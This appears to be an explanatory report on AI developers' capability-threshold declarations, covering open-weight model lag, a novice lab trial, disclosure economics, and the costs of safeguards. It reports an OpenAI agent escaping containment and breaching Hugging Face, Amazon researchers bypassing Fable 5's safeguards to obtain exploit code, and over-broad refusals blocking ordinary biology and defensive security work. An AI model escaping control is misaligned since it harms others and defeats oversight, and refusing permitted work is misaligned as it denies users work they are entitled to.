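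The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind the leading models. This estimate covers only cyber tasks. CAISI's later comparison of Kimi K3 is less certain about cyber ability. CAISI called the comparison preliminary and based its cyber estimate on a single test with 41 tasks. It had used more tasks and more kinds of attack to test the other models.

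These tests suggest that the leading Chinese models were weaker than the best American models of the same date. They provide much less evidence that the Chinese models were weaker than the models that first led American companies to declare thresholds reached, because those models were already many months old. They also provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities in biology. V4 Pro's score included natural science, and CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on general science questions, but answering such questions well is very different from helping someone grow and release a pathogen.

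### When does an open-weight model reach a declared level?

Adding the lag to the date of an earlier declaration gives a rough answer. The table uses CAISI's eight-month estimate for biology, because there is no biology-specific one, and the British estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity.

| Declared model | Declaration | Date | Assumed lag | Estimated date for an open-weight equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
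| Claude Opus 4 | Biology: cannot rule out the need for ASL-3 | May 2025 | 8 months | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Biology: High, as a precaution | August 2025 | 8 months | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber: High, as a precaution | February 2026 | 4 to 7 months | June to September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber: Critical | September 2026 | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |

The date for GPT-5 has some direct support, since CAISI placed V4 Pro, released in April 2026, near GPT-5. OpenAI had treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology since its release. On this estimate, an open-weight model without a comparable declaration reached the general level of a declared model within about eight months.

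The biology estimates assume that models lag by the same amount in helping with weapons as in coding, mathematics and general science. The lags could differ, because a Chinese developer might train its models heavily on code and hardly at all on virology, or the other way round. Meta's results suggest that the best open-weight models were not far behind in biology, but those results each describe a single point in time and can't be converted into a lag in months.

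All the estimates assume a constant lag. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the lag may be growing, because American companies now use AI to develop their next models faster. A growing lag would make the estimated dates later. The dates would be earlier if users found ways to get more ability from the same weights, for example by retraining them or connecting them to better tools. Developers also have models before they release them, so an American model may have reached a level before the date in the table.

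A model can also match a declared model without reaching the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2025 declarations because they were unsure whether their models had reached it, and the models may have been well below it. An open-weight model that matches GPT-5 therefore gives others about as much reason for concern as GPT-5 gave OpenAI, but matching GPT-5 does not prove that a model is dangerous. The estimated date of early 2027 for matching Astra is more worrying, because OpenAI named Astra as Critical without that doubt.

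### From a test score to a laboratory

All the biology scores above come from written or computer-based tasks. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of those with AI did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

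This contrasts sharply with the written tests, on which models of that period were already beating expert virologists, and with Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people using the model scored 2.5 times as high on written plans as those without it. A model can evidently improve a plan a great deal without helping a beginner carry it out. If doubling the experts' score makes so little visible difference in the lab, the three-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can hardly matter.

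But the trial does not rule out that the models helped. The groups were about equal in size, so the two percentages amount to roughly four people against five. The margin of error on the difference is seven or eight points either way, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate, to about 12 per cent, without the trial detecting it. Because almost everyone failed the whole sequence, the trial could also easily have missed help with parts of it. Participants with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant amount.

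The result also applies only to novices and to models from mid-2025. The experts who examined ChatGPT agent thought people with some laboratory experience would benefit most. A determined attacker could spend more time and make more attempts than a volunteer. The Panoplia Laboratories trial that Google drew on for Gemini 3 Pro was similar to this one, and may be the same trial.

### Were the declarers too cautious?

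The trial is the best available check on the first declarations because it used models of the same generation as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Its results suggest that the declarations overstated the danger from novices, at least if we read them as claims that the models were dangerous. Google later concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had been below its Critical Capability Level, which also suggests that the danger was overstated.

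But both companies had made a weaker claim, that they could not rule the danger out, and a trial with 153 people did not rule it out either. This is a weakness in the standard. If even a large laboratory trial cannot rule out that a model nearly doubles people's success rate, a developer that must rule out significant help will declare that almost every capable model has reached the threshold, and readers will learn very little from each new declaration.

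OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity because it did well on three tests, while admitting that it could not be certain the model had reached that level. The tests, which OpenAI uses as "canaries", or early warnings, are hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI says a model must do well on all three to be High, but that doing well does not prove that it is. The simulated networks contain fewer distractions than real ones and have no defenders who might notice and stop the attack.

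There were good reasons to doubt GPT-5.4's High rating. The model completed 11 of 15 attacks on the simulated networks, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and its failures included the attack that required it to learn and evade the network's detection rules. The security company Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, found that it chained flaws together quickly but did worse in long operations that required a consistent plan. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture", which is much more modest than the level's name suggests.

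In cybersecurity, though, this caution does not look excessive in hindsight. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical about seven months after it first treated a model as High. A company that had waited for proof that its models had reached High would have had little time to prepare for Critical.

The argument that some developers were too cautious is stronger in biology. If models with virology scores near 50 per cent give novices little practical help, Google's lower finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been more accurate than OpenAI's and Meta's higher ones. The open-weight models would also be less alarming, but a developer that released one without testing it would still be at fault, since it would only have been lucky. Models have improved since the trial, however, and as of early October 2026 no laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model appeared to have been published.

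## When does it pay a company to declare?

A company gains by declaring a capability threshold reached if it would be worse off staying silent. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers who know more than their buyers about what they are selling. Their best-known result is that such a seller should not gain by staying silent, because buyers will assume the worst. But this result depends on conditions that threshold findings mostly don't meet, so a developer can often expect to gain by saying nothing. Competition may also keep two companies silent even though both would do better if both declared.

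### Why buyers should distrust silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. He may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Since the buyer always assumes the worst that the statement allows, the seller does best to give the true number.

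Economists call this unravelling. Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, outsiders will assume an average of 2.9 for the rest. Everyone above 2.9 then gains by revealing their grades too, which lowers the average of the remaining students to 2.45. This continues until only the student with the lowest grades has nothing to gain by revealing them.

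Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman and a buyer, and suggested that it also applies to a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. He called the buyer's best attitude "extreme skepticism". In a second version, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. People could read model cards the same way. xAI's card for Grok 4 omitted the share of restricted biology and chemistry questions that the model answered, and Milgrom's buyer would have assumed the figure was unfavourable.

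Regulators can be badly wrong if they infer from a developer's silence that its model has reached a threshold. The inference would work if the developer of the safest model announced how far it was below the threshold, the developer of the next safest followed, and so on until only models at or past the threshold had no statement. Regulators would then hardly need declarations. But Meta gave Llama 4 no risk level in biology, and the model's low virology score suggests that it was weak, not that Meta was hiding a dangerous result.

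### A finding is harder to check than a box of apples

Grossman assumes that buyers can verify every statement after the sale at no cost. His counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim too vague for patients to check. Many threshold findings are closer to the doctor's claim. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below its safety thresholds, but did not publish the thresholds. Even when a developer publishes its cut-offs, the finding may rest on judgement, as it did for Claude Opus 4. A developer with a dangerous model can then claim to be below the threshold at little risk, so readers have less reason to believe a developer that truthfully says the same.

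Grossman suggests a warranty for qualities that buyers can't check. A car maker may be unable to prove its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down. A maker of bad cars can't afford that promise. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any catastrophe its model helped to cause. But the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and it might be impossible to show which model the attacker used. The promise would therefore cost a careless developer much less than it should.

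Grossman concluded that no law requiring disclosure is needed where disclosure costs nothing. He wrote that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and advised readers to treat his conclusion about the law with "extreme caution". He also thought that a broad duty to disclose could do harm, because sellers who feared lawsuits would publish so much that buyers could no longer find what mattered. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, is very long but leaves its main point unclear.

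### When speaking is costly

In 1983, Verrecchia worked out the case where disclosure costs money. In the version in Smith's lecture, if every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each apple is worth one unit of money, and revealing the number costs the seller 10 units, then sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent. Buyers assume that a silent seller has 10 apples, the average for this group, and pay 10 units. A seller with exactly 20 apples also ends up with 10 units if he reveals the number, because he gets 20 and pays 10. If the cost rises to 25, everyone with fewer than 50 apples stays silent.

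Companies also withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more, according to a later result of Verrecchia's cited in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001). Evidence about biological weapons is far from precise, so by this result we would expect companies to disclose less about them than about cyberattacks, where tests are more direct.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs a company the same whether the news is good or bad. For AI developers, bad news costs more to disclose, because a company that declares a threshold reached usually has to add safeguards, while one that announces a result below the threshold does not. Even with that difference, a company could not hide a dangerous model by staying silent if developers of safe models could cheaply prove that theirs were safe. Those developers would do so, and anyone could then identify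 the dangerous models by the missing proof.

The expense of proving a model safe protects companies that stay silent. A developer may need specialists, months of work and a trial with volunteers, and it may have to keep its best evidence secret because that evidence would help an attacker. Some developers of safe models will decide that the proof isn't worth the effort and say nothing, so a developer with a dangerous model can also stay silent without standing out.

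### When nobody knows whether the company has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the company's later earnings. One reason economists have taken from this work is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has the information. A manager who has nothing to report usually can't prove it, so one who stays silent may not be withholding anything.

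In the apple example, suppose half the sellers have never counted their apples. Buyers then can't assume that a silent seller has an empty box. According to the equations in Smith's lecture, sellers who have counted will stay silent if they have fewer than about 41 apples. If only one seller in ten hasn't counted, the cut-off falls to about 24. Dye found the same pattern in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, where a company withheld less when investors were more likely to know whether it had received information.

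This probably best explains why developers without a framework are comfortable staying silent. An outsider usually doesn't know if such a developer has tested whether its model can help with biological weapons, so a missing finding proves very little. The newspaper report that DeepSeek tests for frontier risks but keeps the results private should make its silence more suspicious than that of a company whose testing is unknown. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta gave up most of this protection when they promised to test their models and report on them. If one of them released a leading model without a finding, readers would know that it either had a result or had broken its promise.

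A company also has less reason to declare if nobody will notice that the finding is missing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have a harmful effect that only some buyers know to ask about. In the model, the company is less likely to disclose the effect when more buyers are unaware of it. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* makes a related point about investors. If share prices don't fully reflect the bad news that silence implies, companies feel less pressure to disclose and do so less. Most people who use a chatbot have presumably never heard of a capability threshold, and are unlikely to change products because a report doesn't mention one.

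### Bad news for a regulator, good news for a customer

A developer deciding whether to declare a threshold reached has two audiences that want different things. If it declares that a model has reached a cybersecurity threshold, a regulator learns that the model could be dangerous, and a security company learns that it is probably very good at finding flaws. Silence is just as ambiguous, since it could indicate either a dangerous model or a weak one.

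A declaration has limited value as an advertisement, though, because a developer can impress customers with its coding or mathematics scores and leave out biology. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer in which another party can harm a company and is more likely to do so when the company's news is better. In some outcomes, the company discloses only middling results. A developer in this position would advertise its AI model's abilities up to the point where a regulator might step in, and say little about anything beyond that.

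### Two companies with the same finding

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how competition affects the choice. Two companies, A and B, have each found that their AI model has reached a threshold. Each must decide whether to declare it without knowing what the other will do.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | What a company gains by declaring, such as a regulator's trust | 3 |
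| c | What declaring costs it, such as safeguards and delay | 10 |
| d | The business it loses if it declares and its rival does not | 6 |
| L | What a silent company loses if outsiders discover its finding | 40 |
| q | The chance that they discover it | Varies |

If both companies declare, each ends up with b − c, or −7. If both stay silent, each expects to lose qL, or 40q, where q is the chance of discovery. The two outcomes are equally bad when q is 7/40, or 17.5 per cent. Above that, both companies are better off if both declare.

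But A controls only its own choice. Suppose the business a lone declarer loses goes to its silent rival. If B declares, A gets −7 by declaring too, or 6 − 40q by staying silent and taking B's customers. If B stays silent, A gets −13 by declaring alone, or −40q by also staying silent. In both cases, declaring is better for A only if q is above 13/40, or 32.5 per cent. In general, the pair does better if both declare when q is above (c − b)/L, but each company prefers to declare only when q is above (c − b + d)/L.

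The companies will stay silent against their common interest when q is between 17.5 and 32.5 per cent. The table shows the results when q is 25 per cent, with A's first and B's second.

| | B declares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A declares** | −7, −7 | −13, −4 |
| **A stays silent** | −4, −13 | −10, −10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A does 3 better by staying silent, whether B declares (−4 instead of −7) or stays silent (−10 instead of −13). The same is true for B, so both stay silent and get −10, although both would have got −7 if they had declared. A promise to declare together wouldn't solve the problem, because each company would still gain 3 by breaking it.

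### If the customers go to a third company

The result changes if a lone declarer's customers leave for some other company, C, instead of the silent rival. They might do this if they dislike the new safeguards and think C's product is the closest substitute. A silent company then gains nothing when its rival declares. With q still at 25 per cent, the results are:

| | B declares | B stays silent |
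|---|---|---|
| **A declares** | −7, −7 | −13, −10 |
| **A stays silent** | −10, −13 | −10, −10 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B declares, A prefers to declare as well (−7 against −10). If B stays silent, A prefers silence (−10 against −13). This is a coordination problem. Both companies want to declare together, but neither wants to declare alone, so if each expects the other to stay silent, both will.

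With these numbers, A should declare if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to declare. That threshold would rise to about 83 per cent if the chance of discovery were 20 per cent, and fall to about 17 per cent if the chance were 30 per cent.

In the coordination problem, either a believable assurance or one company going first is enough to get both companies to declare. Once A has declared, B does better by following, and A can foresee this. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that goes first gets −13 while its rival gains the customers, so an agreement to declare would need a penalty for breaking it.

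This version assumes that customers leave a company that declares alone but stay if both declare, perhaps because they then regard the safeguards as normal. If customers instead leave both for C, each company gets −13 when both declare and −10 when both stay silent. Both companies then do better by staying silent together, unless C also declares or the chance of discovery rises above 32.5 per cent.

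A prisoner's dilemma can also turn into a coordination problem if A's declaration makes people suspicious of B. Suppose the customers go to B again, but A's declaration leads outsiders to examine B's similar model, raising the chance of discovery from 25 to 35 per cent. B now gets −8 (6 − 14) by staying silent and −7 by declaring, so it declares too. This happens only if outsiders have some reason to think the two models are comparable.

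### Avoiding the duty by not testing

Both companies in the model already have their findings, but a company can also decide not to look. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing whatever it learns or by not acquiring the information.

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) compares voluntary and compulsory disclosure when sellers can choose whether to acquire information. Harvard Law School explains his reasoning with a landowner who could hire a surveyor before selling. If disclosure is voluntary, the owner can use a good report to ask for a higher price and withhold a bad one, so he has too much incentive to order surveys. If he must disclose the report, he orders one only when he expects it to raise the value of the land by more than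 it costs. A duty to disclose therefore reduces investigation. In Shavell's model this is an improvement, and he concludes that imposing the duty on sellers is socially desirable.

That conclusion may not carry over to AI. Oren Bar-Gill and Ariel Porat point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that it assumes the seller and buyer know the same amount before the investigation. If the seller already knows more, a duty to disclose no longer gives the best result, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better. A developer usually knows more, because it has trained the model and watched its staff use it before any formal test for dangerous abilities.

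Another, more basic difference from the landowner is who benefits from the information. A survey mostly affects the value of the land, so the owner has good reason to weigh its benefits against its cost. But much of the benefit of testing for dangerous capabilities goes to people who might otherwise be victims of an attack, so a developer that counts only its own gains will test too little. A duty to disclose bad results gives it a further reason not to test.

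The two-company model can show the effect. Suppose that new rules raise the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, with the customers going to the silent rival as in the prisoner's dilemma. A company that holds a finding now prefers to declare it. But suppose that it can also skip the test. Outsiders may still discover, with the same probability, that its model was past the threshold, but the company can truthfully claim that it didn't know, and so loses only 10 instead of 40. If A's model is in fact past the threshold, its results are:

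| A's choice | If B declares | If B does not declare |
|---|---|---|
| Test and declare | −7 | −13 |
| Test and stay silent | −14 | −20 |
| Do not test | +1 | −5 |

Not testing beats declaring by 8 in both cases. The rules give A a reason to declare a finding if it makes one, but they also give it a reason not to test. Declaring would be the better choice only if the loss for being caught without a test exceeded 26.

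Company A must decide whether to test before it knows the result, but this doesn't change the comparison much, because if its model is below the threshold, it has nothing to declare either way. Testing costs money, which makes skipping it more attractive, but a result below the threshold might reassure customers or regulators.

The burden of proof matters much more. If a company must declare only when tests show that its model has reached the threshold, it can avoid declaring by not running the tests. Under a rule like Anthropic's, which requires the company to show that its model is safe, a company without test results has to add the safeguards anyway.

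A developer could still run undemanding tests. If it gives the model few attempts and poor tools, the model may score low enough to support a claim that it is below the threshold. That result is more useful to the developer than no result. Outsiders would need to know both the scores and how the developer ran the tests.

### What the model leaves out

The companies in the model care only about their own profits, but the people who run real ones may also want to warn the public or prevent an attack. In the prisoner's dilemma above, silence is worth only 3 more than declaring, so a company that valued the warning itself at more than 3 would declare even if its rival stayed silent. The results also leave out the public's losses from an attack, so joint silence may be best for both companies when q is below 17.5 per cent and still be very bad for everyone else.

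Employees who disagree with a company's silence can also put pressure on the company by resigning, refusing to work on the release or telling a journalist. In the model, a leak raises q, and resignations make silence worse for the company even if no finding gets out.

The cost c covers both the safeguards and the declaration itself, but a company can add safeguards without declaring anything. Suppose safeguards account for 8 of the 10 and the company has decided to add them anyway. Declaring then costs only 2 more, and each company prefers to declare once q passes 12.5 per cent. This may help explain Anthropic's first declaration, since the company had chosen its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had the test results. But xAI had also already put filters on its products, and it declared nothing, so low extra cost can't be the whole explanation. These numbers are invented, and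 it would take evidence to establish what declaring really costs developers.

The example also assumes that the two companies face this choice only once, while real developers release several models a year. Suppose A and B expect to face it repeatedly, and each will declare as long as the other always has. If one stays silent, it gains 3 in that round, but both then stay silent, which leaves it 3 worse off in every later round. With the numbers in the first payoff table, both will keep declaring if they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. But A can respond to B's silence only if it finds out that B had something to declare, which outsiders often don't know.

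Finally, the threshold is fixed in the model, but real developers choose their own and can change them. A company that expects to reach its threshold could raise it. It would then have nothing to declare or conceal, and it could still take customers from a rival that declared under a stricter definition. Its main risk would be that critics noticed the change. Anthropic and Google have both redefined thresholds, and Meta replaced its whole framework twice in 2026. They may have had sound scientific reasons, but a company that only wanted to avoid a declaration could make the same kind of change and give the same reasons.

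## Does declaring cost a developer money, customers or time?

The safeguards that follow a declaration have used computing power and staff time, frustrated customers and lost developers some sales. The declaration itself seems to have been much less of a burden, although declaring makes the safeguards harder to avoid. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published far more about these effects than its rivals.

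### Computing power, staff and stored data

Anthropic's classifiers are AI models too, so running them costs money. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the main model. A company spending 100 million dollars a month on running the model would have paid almost 24 million more.

Anthropic then made the system stricter and much cheaper to run. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that reading each answer together with its question let a classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but needed 50 per cent more computation. The company therefore put a filter in front of it. The filter examines numbers that the main model already calculates while it writes, so it needs almost no extra computation, and it passes only suspicious exchanges to the more computationally demanding classifiers.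 The full system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak.

A computing cost of 1 per cent is hardly a reason to avoid declaring. Staff may cost more. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has not said how much this cost, but these people could have been building products.

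Monitoring also requires the company to store what customers write. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic began to keep all traffic to its two newest models for 30 days, even where it had agreed to store nothing. This is a serious matter for a bank or a hospital. Anthropic has since worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic has in effect suspended part of a safeguard for these customers, presumably because it did not want to lose them.

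### Wrongful refusals

The first classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The later ones refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the refusals aren't spread evenly across users. If biologists sent one request in 100 and got all the refusals, the classifiers would be refusing 5 per cent of their harmless requests.

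With Fable 5, Anthropic accepted far more refusals. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards so that the company can sell it to everyone. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests.

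NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected users' complaints from July about blocked questions on caterpillars, mitochondria and the main unsolved problems in cancer research. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Social media screenshots can't show how common such refusals were, but Anthropic did not dispute that its filters were too broad.

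In August Anthropic reported that it had cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology and drug development. In September Fable 5.1 reduced interruptions from the cyber safeguards by about 60 per cent, partly because Anthropic had relaxed its rules to let users look for software vulnerabilities, so not all of the reduction came from more accurate filters.

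Refusals can also lower a model's published scores. In its own comparison on a computer-use test, Anthropic gave Fable 5 zero for every task that triggered the safeguards. The benchmarking group BridgeMind reported a much larger effect when Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, with the model's debugging score falling from 86.2 to 25.9. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported the result and noted that nobody had independently verified it.

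In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick tried to measure what a scientist loses when a model refuses to answer. They asked several models how a soap-like plant compound bursts human cells in patient samples, which makes the DNA of any microbes easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered for $2.15, and Quick, an expert in the method, scored the answer at 75 per cent. Answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro, for five cents, and Kimi K3, for 99 cents, both scored 85 per cent.

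Those two scores come from the models' maximum effort setting, while the researchers ran Opus 5 one step lower. At that lower setting, the open-weight models scored between 60 and 75 per cent, so they matched Opus 5 at best. The test also used only one question and one grader. It still shows that a biologist whom Claude turns away can get a good answer elsewhere for almost nothing.

Companies that made the same kind of declaration differ in how strict their filters are. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug developers rely on them. OpenAI has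 treated its leading models as High in biology since 2025, so a declaration evidently leaves a company considerable room to decide how much to refuse.

A company that has declared nothing can have the same problem. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports a test by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists. The test mixes routine biology tasks with 46 dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 per cent of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones. Each rival model either carried out at least half of the dangerous tasks or failed to complete at least half of the routine ones.

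xAI presents this as a victory, and its post does not give the rivals' scores. But Grok also left about a third of the routine work undone, some of it perhaps for lack of skill. If the rest were refusals, they can't be a cost of declaring, because xAI has never declared a threshold reached.

### Smaller markets and later releases

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders from April 2026, because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, once it considered the safeguards strong enough. So for about two months, it could not sell what was probably its best model to most of its customers.

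The delay would have been longer if Anthropic had insisted on accurate filters. It writes that waiting for better biology safeguards would have held up Fable 5 by weeks or months. A company can thus release early with crude filters that annoy people, as Anthropic did, or release late with good ones.

The restrictions also cover some of the abilities that customers would pay most for. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. In September, only vetted organisations in the United States could use the model, and the public version passed protein-design requests to a weaker model. Other drug companies therefore could not buy an ability that Anthropic was advertising to them.

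OpenAI restricted less of its product, limiting GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions rather than the whole model, so the lost business should be mostly in security work. Neither company has published an estimate of lost sales.

Anthropic's cyber restrictions are also weak evidence about whether a developer loses money, customers or time by declaring a threshold reached. Anthropic restricted the Mythos models because it thought their hacking ability dangerous, and it could have done so without any system of thresholds. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks when it released Claude Opus 4, and in September 2026 it still placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower risk category of a separate compliance framework.

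### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The US government put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls on 12 June, three days after their release. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the White House's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. and that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The order also affected Anthropic's many foreign-born employees, who needed the models for their work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

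The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results. It also says that the government's testers at CAISI agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but that doesn't mean they thought the bypass was harmless.

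The suspension was therefore a response to a reported failure of safeguards, which could also have happened to a company that had declared nothing. The declarations and warnings may still have contributed, because officials have more reason to worry about a bypass if the developer has told them that the abilities behind the safeguards are dangerous. Goldman (2026) recalled in Fortune that Anthropic had at first considered Mythos-class models too dangerous to release. But declaring cannot be enough to cause a suspension. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity, and the model could also produce the exploit code, yet the order applied only to Anthropic's models.

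The direct loss was probably modest for a company of Anthropic's size. At its annualised revenue of about 47 billion dollars in May, halting all sales for 18 days would have cost it about 2.3 billion. The real loss must have been far smaller, because customers could keep using Anthropic's other models and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

Some of the effects lasted longer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It promised the government early access to its most advanced models, along with dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing. It also called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

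### Have customers gone elsewhere?

The best-documented case involves the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose systems were breached in July 2026 by an OpenAI agent that had escaped containment. Soni and Singh report that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack data with leading American models, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes its complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", while the hosted models' guardrails had blocked Hugging Face's own investigation.

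The case is awkward for the companies that declare, because the refusals hindered the victim and did nothing to stop the attacker. A substitute was also available. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks on its own and cost roughly half as much to run. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities.

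But a customer who needs another model for one job may keep paying for the first. Constantinides and Quick recommend a backup for tasks that Claude refuses, not a replacement for Claude. Anthropic also reduces the risk of losing customers by having a less capable Claude model answer most blocked requests. Even a company that does switch to GLM-5.2 might do so because the model is cheaper, or because the company wants to keep confidential data on its own computers.

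There are good examples of people turning to open-weight models after a refusal, along with threats to cancel and worries about Chinese competition, but no count of customers lost. Anthropic could produce one because it sharply reduced its biology refusals in August. It could compare cancellations before and after the reduction, both among biologists and among customers whose work the filters never affected.

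### Anthropic grew while it declared

Anthropic's growth suggests that declaring is not ruinous. It made the earliest declaration and kept declaring, yet its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about 1 billion dollars at the start of 2025 to over 47 billion in May 2026, doubling roughly every three months. It confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before Fable 5 came out, and when the suspension ended, Fortune (2026) put its private valuation at roughly 1 trillion dollars.

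These figures rule out a penalty large enough to stop a strong company from growing. They do not show that declaring is free, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned if it had not declared. If declarations and safeguards had cost it a tenth of its sales, its revenue would have been about 52 billion without them. That loss of about 5 billion a year would be enormous, but it would not be visible in revenue growing this fast.

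The declared models were also among the strongest on the market. Customers bought them for programming and office work, and the general ability that made them useful probably helped bring them close to the thresholds. A weaker model from the same company would have needed no declaration and might well have sold worse. Comparing the sales of declared and undeclared models would therefore make declaring look better for business than it is.

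The revenue figure also predates the broad filters of Fable 5 and the suspension, which both came in June 2026. Until that spring, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a narrow range of requests, and most customers probably never noticed them. The growth to 47 billion is therefore fair evidence that customers tolerate narrow safeguards, but hardly any evidence of how they respond to broad filters or a suspension.

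### Are declarations advertising, or lobbying?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to an essay by one of Anthropic's founders by accusing the company of spreading fear as a strategy for regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour one's own company. The next month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the charge more sharply in response to a report on hackers who had used Claude. He said that people were using dubious studies to frighten the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Neither man was responding to a threshold declaration, but the charge fits declarations at least as well, because in them a company describes its own product as dangerous.

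Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the accusations in October. He wrote that startups were among the company's most important customers, and that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

That is a good answer for startups but not for open-weight developers of any size. A rule requiring every model past a threshold to keep effective safeguards would formally apply to everyone equally, but Anthropic could comply by improving its filters, while a company that publishes its weights might have to stop publishing them. Anthropic would gain from such a rule, since its customers are turning to open-weight models when Claude refuses.

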